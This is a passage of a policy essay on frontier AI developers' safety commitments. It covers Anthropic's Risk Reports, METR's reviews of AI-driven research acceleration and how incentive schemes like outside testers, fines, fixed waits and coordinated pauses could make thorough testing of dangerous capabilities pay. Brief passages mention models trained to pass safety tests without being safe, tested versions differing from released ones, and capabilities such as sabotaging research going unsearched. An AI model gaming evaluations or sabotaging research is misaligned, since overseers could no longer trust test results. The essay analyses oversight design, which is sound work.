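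Karnofsky predicted that a company would assess its risks more honestly once a bad finding no longer forced it to stop. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and these allow a first test of that prediction.

The February report, the first under the new policy, gives it little support. The report relied on the survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. Besides criticising the survey, METR (2026) pointed out an omission that became important within months: the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely.

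The second report, published on 14 August, was more forthcoming. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was 186 pages long and raised two of its four risk ratings, although none went above "low". The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, because of an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosed it in the report.

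In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz liked that Anthropic's report discussed both the absolute risk and the company's own contribution to it. He found it odd that the core threats did not include cyberattacks. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in the report but left its conclusions unchanged. If he is right, Anthropic became more willing to describe problems but not to act on them.

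METR reviewed two parts of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. METR examined the part on automated research much more deeply, and that examination produced the clearest disagreement.

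### How fast Anthropic was accelerating

Under the current policy, Anthropic crosses its AI research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" double the earlier rate of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

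Gains in AI multiply, so doubling the rate of progress means squaring a year's improvement. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher threshold than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily yield twice the progress.

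Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July to exclude cases in which AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. In such a case, AI could be making progress dramatically faster than it otherwise would be, but Anthropic reasoned that the trend might be continuing rather than accelerating. The argument is reasonable, but the August report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, only a week after the new definition took effect. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the older wording would have given a different answer.

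The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

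METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible, though it did not say likely, that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR reported that most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

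The August statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate of 1.97 was to 2, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Six months after dropping the pause rule, Anthropic was more candid about the same evidence in private than in public. It may have wanted to keep useful information from competitors, but that is a weak explanation for the wording, since it later let METR publish the 1.97 figure.

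On the same day, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given it internal data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts and interviews with staff. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate is limited to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted this qualification when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

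Outsiders would have struggled to reach this result alone. The results from internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that this is what happened.

Readers still cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic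 had made redactions, so the public got a credible verdict but little of the evidence behind it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

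### The announcement in a securities filing

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic amended its prospectus twice in about two weeks. Zinner compared the three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before, and also said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on what its existing models had shown. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

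A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other is a forecast. There is good reason to let forecasts count, because test scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind the tested models is over, so a rule that relied on scores would always take effect late. But nobody outside Anthropic can test the forecast, because the company does not say in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

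This is the strongest evidence for Karnofsky's prediction. Under the old policy, a comparable finding would have required at least ASL-4 security, which he thought might take a pause of years to reach. The new policy let Anthropic make the finding without stopping anything, and it did so based on expectations, before any single model clearly met the definition.

But other explanations fit equally well. A company selling shares can be sued by investors if it leaves out an important risk, and it may also want them to know that its research is speeding up. METR had published its estimate five days earlier, after a long investigation that Anthropic knew about. The underlying evidence had also become stronger since August. A company that still had a pause rule could have made the same statement for any of these reasons.

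We cannot separate these causes using one company's reports, because between February and November Anthropic changed its models, its threshold and its legal position, and gave outside reviewers much better access. A useful comparison would need companies with similar evidence and different rules. OpenAI is a rough example, and its conduct does not support the prediction. It announced in August that Astra might be Critical, although its framework still required it to hold back work that lacked safeguards. A company can evidently make a frank finding when the halt is short and the safeguards are achievable. Karnofsky's argument may apply mainly to findings that would stop a company for years.

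### What followed from the finding

Because Anthropic met the threshold, its policy calls for it to complete the moonshot security projects and keep central logs of all critical AI development. AI systems are to search these logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic is also to run systematic alignment assessments that use interpretability and test its own auditing methods. Its internal red team must outperform its bug bounties, as it had already done in October for the company's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's risk reports must describe progress on all of this and are subject to review by at least one independent expert organisation.

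The review requirement is probably the most demanding for a company that wants to control what outsiders know. If a report covers a model past the threshold and its redactions matter to a reader's judgement, Anthropic must give outside reviewers a version with only legally necessary redactions and let them publish their criticism. The start date for this requirement is less clear because the company based its finding on future models. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. The next Risk Report is due by about mid-February 2027.

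None of these tasks has to be finished before development continues, but Anthropic still paused 20 days after the filing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed principles for AI legislation.

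Anthropic therefore held back its models without a pause rule, in circumstances much like those the old rule had described. This supports its claim that it would consider pausing when its policy did not require it, and counts against critics who expected the rewrite to end such pauses. But Anthropic also had other reasons to stop, since it was asking governments to slow its competitors, which would have been hard to do while releasing models as fast as before. The pause covers general release, whereas the AI research threshold concerns what models do inside the company, so the pause does not by itself prevent a new model from helping to build the next one.

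## Rules that make thorough testing pay

In the cost model, thorough testing costs a developer without early safeguards much more than light testing, mainly because it finds more dangers. A better rule could take the choice of tests away from the developer, raise the cost of missing a danger or lower the cost of finding one, or delay models by a fixed time whatever the tests show. Regulators and researchers have tried some of these ideas on polluters.

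### Outside testers

With an outside tester, the developer can no longer lower the chance of finding a danger by choosing a weak search. If the tester catches a share d of dangerous models, the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, excluding the price of the tests, is 30 + 78d without early safeguards and 63 + 4.5d with them. Early safeguards are cheaper when d is above about 0.45, so even a tester that misses half of all dangerous models gives the developer a reason to build safeguards early.

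The developer would still prefer a lenient tester. A developer with no safeguards saves about $39 million per release by replacing a tester that catches 90 percent of dangers with one that catches 40 percent. A tester that depends on the developer for business therefore has a strong reason to be lenient.

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same conflict of interest. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the measurements.

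Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
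- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For example, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded it. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

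Plants with the new auditors also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. This result is less certain than the one on honesty because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions but often stayed above the legal limit, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. An honest report put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

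The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can still invent readings. If plants choose their auditors, those known for leniency still win customers, even with some checks. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

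### What carries over to AI

AI developers usually choose their outside testers, decide how long they have to test and can stop inviting them. Under the Gujarat remedy, an independent body would assign testers, pay them from a levy on all developers and set a minimum testing time. The group that had only three weeks with OpenAI's o3 could then have asked that body, rather than OpenAI, for more time.

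Checking testers' work would be much harder for AI models than for chimney emissions. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them cheated or made a mistake. But two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. If testers earned more for agreeing with each other, they might all settle on the same weak method.

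Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that may suit AI better, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A government could have developers train a harmless but well-hidden skill into some test models and pay testers according to how often they find it. This would reward skilled searching, though a planted skill may be easier or harder to find than a real one.

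Expertise is also scarce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but in their 2023 GovAI paper *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett thought that only METR could act as a common auditor for the leading AI developers. More organisations can test models now, but random assignment does little when there are only a few to choose from. A government that dismissed a bad tester might also struggle to replace it.

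AI testers also need the developer's cooperation. They need access to a model that nobody outside the company has, preferably with its refusals removed, and often to internal data. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was accelerating relied on data the company had agreed to share. A tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, no matter who pays them. Paying testers independently would therefore do little unless they also had a guaranteed right of access.

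Even an honest tester can get misleading results if what they examine differs from what the company normally runs or releases. The Gujarat plants knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested also differed from the one OpenAI released. They suggest that auditors compare the two versions' answers to a secret set of questions, or that computing providers check that the weights match.

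### Penalties for not looking

In the 1990s, the Coors Brewing Company did a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use this case to introduce the problem of punishing violations without discouraging companies from looking for them.

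Suppose a company causes $100 million of harm. The regulator has a 30 percent chance of discovering the harm if the company has investigated, because investigating leaves records, and a 15 percent chance if it hasn't. With a fine of $333 million, a company that investigated expects to pay $100 million, so it will fix the problem whenever fixing it costs less than the harm. But a company that didn't investigate expects to pay only $50 million, so companies have too little reason to investigate.

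Pfaff and Sanchirico also point out that a company may discover a harm that is too expensive to fix, in which case investigating has only raised its chance of being punished. A developer that finds a capability it can't contain is in much the same position.

Their ideal solution is a larger fine for companies that did not investigate. In the example, the regulator would fine those companies $667 million and fine companies that did investigate $333 million. Both would then expect to pay $100 million, so investigating would no longer increase the expected fine. A company that investigated would get the lower fine even if it neither fixed nor reported the problem.

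In the cost model, such a fine works if the expected penalty for each missed danger is about $55 million. The actual fine would have to be larger because many missed dangers are never discovered. If outsiders discovered one in five, the fine would need to be about $275 million, which a leading AI company could pay.

The penalties needed are much less practical when the developer can't contain the capability. If a finding leads to a year-long halt, thorough testing becomes cheaper than light testing only when the expected penalty reaches about $1.5 billion. If only one in five missed dangers comes to light, the fine would have to be about $7.3 billion. A smaller developer might go bankrupt before paying that much, although Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that fines can be as large as necessary.

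They also assume that a company either investigates or doesn't, and that an investigation reveals everything. But a developer that has run only one quiz has investigated in some sense, so a regulator would have to judge how thoroughly it investigated. Regulators usually can't observe this, so the paper proposes several substitutes.

One is to look at how the harm came to light. In the paper's example, 70 percent of the investigating companies that the regulator catches are caught with the help of a revealing internal document, compared with 20 percent of the others. The regulator charges one and a third times the harm if it found such a document and eight times the harm if it didn't. (The paper's text gives the lower figure as one-third, but its sums work only with one and a third.) As a multiple of the harm, the expected fines are then equal:

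- For a company that investigated: (0.21 × 1⅓) + (0.09 × 8) = 1
- For a company that did not: (0.03 × 1⅓) + (0.12 × 8) = 1

Under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose model turned out to be dangerous would pay less if it had kept detailed records of a serious search for dangers. This would reverse the usual legal advice, which is to treat an engineer's written warning as a liability. A developer could keep excellent records of weak tests, so the regulator would need experts who could tell weak tests from serious ones.

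Another substitute is to reduce penalties for harms that companies report themselves. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waived the part of a fine based on a violation's seriousness if the company found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The policy excluded violations that might cause serious harm. The same exclusion in an AI rule would deny leniency to the developers whose findings mattered most.

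Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that a company might confess to small violations so that the regulator would look less closely for large ones. Early evidence is consistent with this. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that the violations companies reported under the agency's policy were minor compared with those the agency's inspectors uncovered. An AI developer might likewise report a biology finding when its filters are ready, but never look for a capability that would force it to pause for a year.

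Shortening the halt is a form of leniency that lowers the cost of a finding, but it soon defeats the purpose of the rule. For a developer without early safeguards, thorough testing is cheaper than light testing only if a finding costs less than about $73 million. The safeguards alone cost $60 million, so the halt would have to last less than three days. It would be safer to protect the developer from fines and lawsuits over what it reports while still requiring it to finish the safeguards, but that protection might not be worth enough to outweigh the cost of a long halt.

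The paper's last proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a fine when a company misses a harm that it would have fixed if it had known. This suits capabilities with affordable safeguards. For example, a developer would pay extra if it failed to notice that its model could help with biological weapons, when a known filter could have contained that capability. The regulator would need to know roughly what the filter costs, but not how hard the developer searched.

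Inverse negligence adds no fine for missing a capability that nobody can contain. Pfaff and Sanchirico address this by making the fine on fixable harms large enough to justify the whole investigation, which works if one investigation uncovers both fixable and unfixable harms. But AI developers can test for each capability separately, so a company could search hard for weapons knowledge to avoid the fine and hardly search for a model's ability to sabotage the company's research.

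A regulator that could watch the search itself would not need any of these substitutes. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that legislation require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. An embedded evaluator could see how much effort the company put into testing for each danger, and when a manager ended a test early. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish has the same problem as any tester who depends on the company for access.

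### A wait that does not depend on test results

A rule can also delay every sufficiently advanced model by the same amount, whether or not anyone has found a danger. Amodei includes a "speed limit" of this kind among his principles for legislation. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) describe it as requiring a company that has trained a new frontier model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for internal AI research. The wait is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise.

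In the cost model, a fixed wait before every release removes the extra delay that follows a dangerous finding. Suppose the wait were 60 days and each day cost the developer $5 million. The developer would lose $300 million whatever its tests showed, and if they revealed a danger, it could build the safeguards during the wait, before anyone used the model. Its other costs would be the same as if it had never promised to halt, so thorough testing would be the cheapest choice.

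This is an expensive way to improve testing. Since 70 percent of the models are below the threshold, an average of $210 million per release would go on delaying safe models. If the developer tested thoroughly under the original rule, its expected delay would cost only $81 million. (Amodei's wait would restrict research rather than sales, so its real cost would be different, but it would delay safe and dangerous models alike in the same way.)

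The wait also gives the developer little positive reason to search. In this example, thorough testing beats light testing by only half a million dollars, so the result would reverse if thorough tests were slightly more expensive. The developer also no longer has a reason to build safeguards early, because it can build any it needs during the wait. A fixed wait therefore weakens both responses that supporters and critics expect from a pause rule. Amodei would combine it with compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, which could give the developer a stronger reason to search.

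The length of the wait also matters. If a finding still stops a model for 60 days until its safeguards are ready, a 14-day wait leaves another 46 days for the developer to lose. The finding would then cost it $290 million instead of $360 million, which is still far too much for thorough testing to pay.

Anthropic has committed that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future models, according to a quotation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing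 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Gould and Bostock estimated with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For the same reason, the wait probably sets a developer back much less than a halt to all its work would, so the developer has less reason to evade it.

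Companies would still have some room for evasion, because someone has to decide when training has ended and whether a model advances the frontier. A company might present one large improvement as several small ones. But once a model is on sale, its general ability is harder to play down than a dangerous skill, because customers choose models for their ability and the company wants to advertise it. A model the company keeps for its own research would be easier to misclassify.

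### Halting competitors together

A promise to pause is most expensive when rivals keep going, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its own. In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, one developer's finding would stop the others as well. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and stops publishing related research.
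3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The developer or an outside investigator works out why the model failed, and the developer adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

The paper describes four versions, which give developers progressively less control:

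| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
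| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought that developers should eventually face a legal requirement, but that a mutual auditor was close to the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. They acknowledged that the scheme's benefits did not yet have empirical evidence behind them.

A shared pause lowers the cost of each day of delay, because customers can't leave for a rival that has also stopped. If this halved the cost of a day to $2.5 million, a finding would cost a developer without early safeguards $210 million instead of $360 million. Thorough testing would then pay if missing a danger cost the developer more than about $237 million, instead of $387 million.

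Under the scheme, a company also gains less by not looking for a danger, because a rival may find it anyway. Suppose five companies have similar models with the same dangerous capability, and four of them test lightly. The chance that at least one of the four finds it is 1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 87 percent. If the fifth company tests thoroughly instead of lightly, it raises the chance of a shared halt by only about 6 percentage points, so at the original prices the extra cost of thorough testing falls from $43 million to about $9 million.

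The fifth company also gains less from testing well, because its tests make a difference only when all four rivals have missed the danger. At those prices, thorough testing would pay only if a miss cost the company about $566 million. Each company might therefore leave the expensive tests to the others. A mutual auditor avoids this by running the same tests on every model.

Alaga and Schuett were more optimistic about these incentives. They expected developers to want their rivals' models, not just their own, to pass the tests, and therefore to invest in safety research and share the results. This is plausible for safeguards that are easy to copy. But companies that dislike pauses would all benefit from easy tests too. Alaga and Schuett also warned that developers may train their models to pass the tests without making them safe. They suggested that evaluators keep some of their questions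 secret and use long tests that involve people.

Companies might also raise false alarms. A leading company might do so to hold back its competitors, and a company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hope that transparent tests and whistleblower protections would deter false alarms, since faking a result would probably involve several teams. Companies might also keep improving their algorithms during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ended.

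Whether one company's discovery of a danger should halt the others depends on how similar their models are. If two models have similar designs, training data and computing power, a danger in one is good evidence of a danger in the other. The paper doesn't settle how to measure similarity, although a great deal of money would depend on it. One compromise would be to pause all similar models briefly while a mutual auditor runs the same test on each, and then keep only those that fail on hold. A company that raised a false alarm would then gain little. But the sooner rivals resume, the more customers the company with the dangerous model loses, so this compromise would protect it less than a full shared pause.

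Alaga and Schuett point out that a company might also break the agreement by releasing its model and paying the penalty, since courts often can't force a company to keep a contract. They suggest tying the penalty to revenue. An agreement between competitors to stop work could also violate antitrust law, and they think developers could reduce this risk by making separate agreements with an auditor.

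Companies outside the scheme are a bigger problem for long pauses. In 2023, the authors expected pauses to be short, which is partly why they thought people worried too much about Chinese developers catching up. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A pact between American companies could cover a 60-day halt much more easily than the years Karnofsky thought Anthropic's higher security levels might need.

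### The auditors that six companies have promised to hire

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December the companies agreed to a timetable, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

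None of these commitments sets a minimum search effort or specifies how long auditors will have with a model, whether they will test versions without refusals, or how much elicitation a company must do. The commitments focus on controls, and an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own testing procedure without asking whether a better one would have found more. In the cost model, such an audit would not change the developer's chance of finding a danger. It might still encourage better safeguards, since the board would hear about missing ones.

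The auditors' role may end up broader. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, who could observe how a company searches. But each company will hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The December commitments include no central pool to pay auditors, no repeat tests and no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version could set the auditors' tasks and stop companies from choosing their own auditors.
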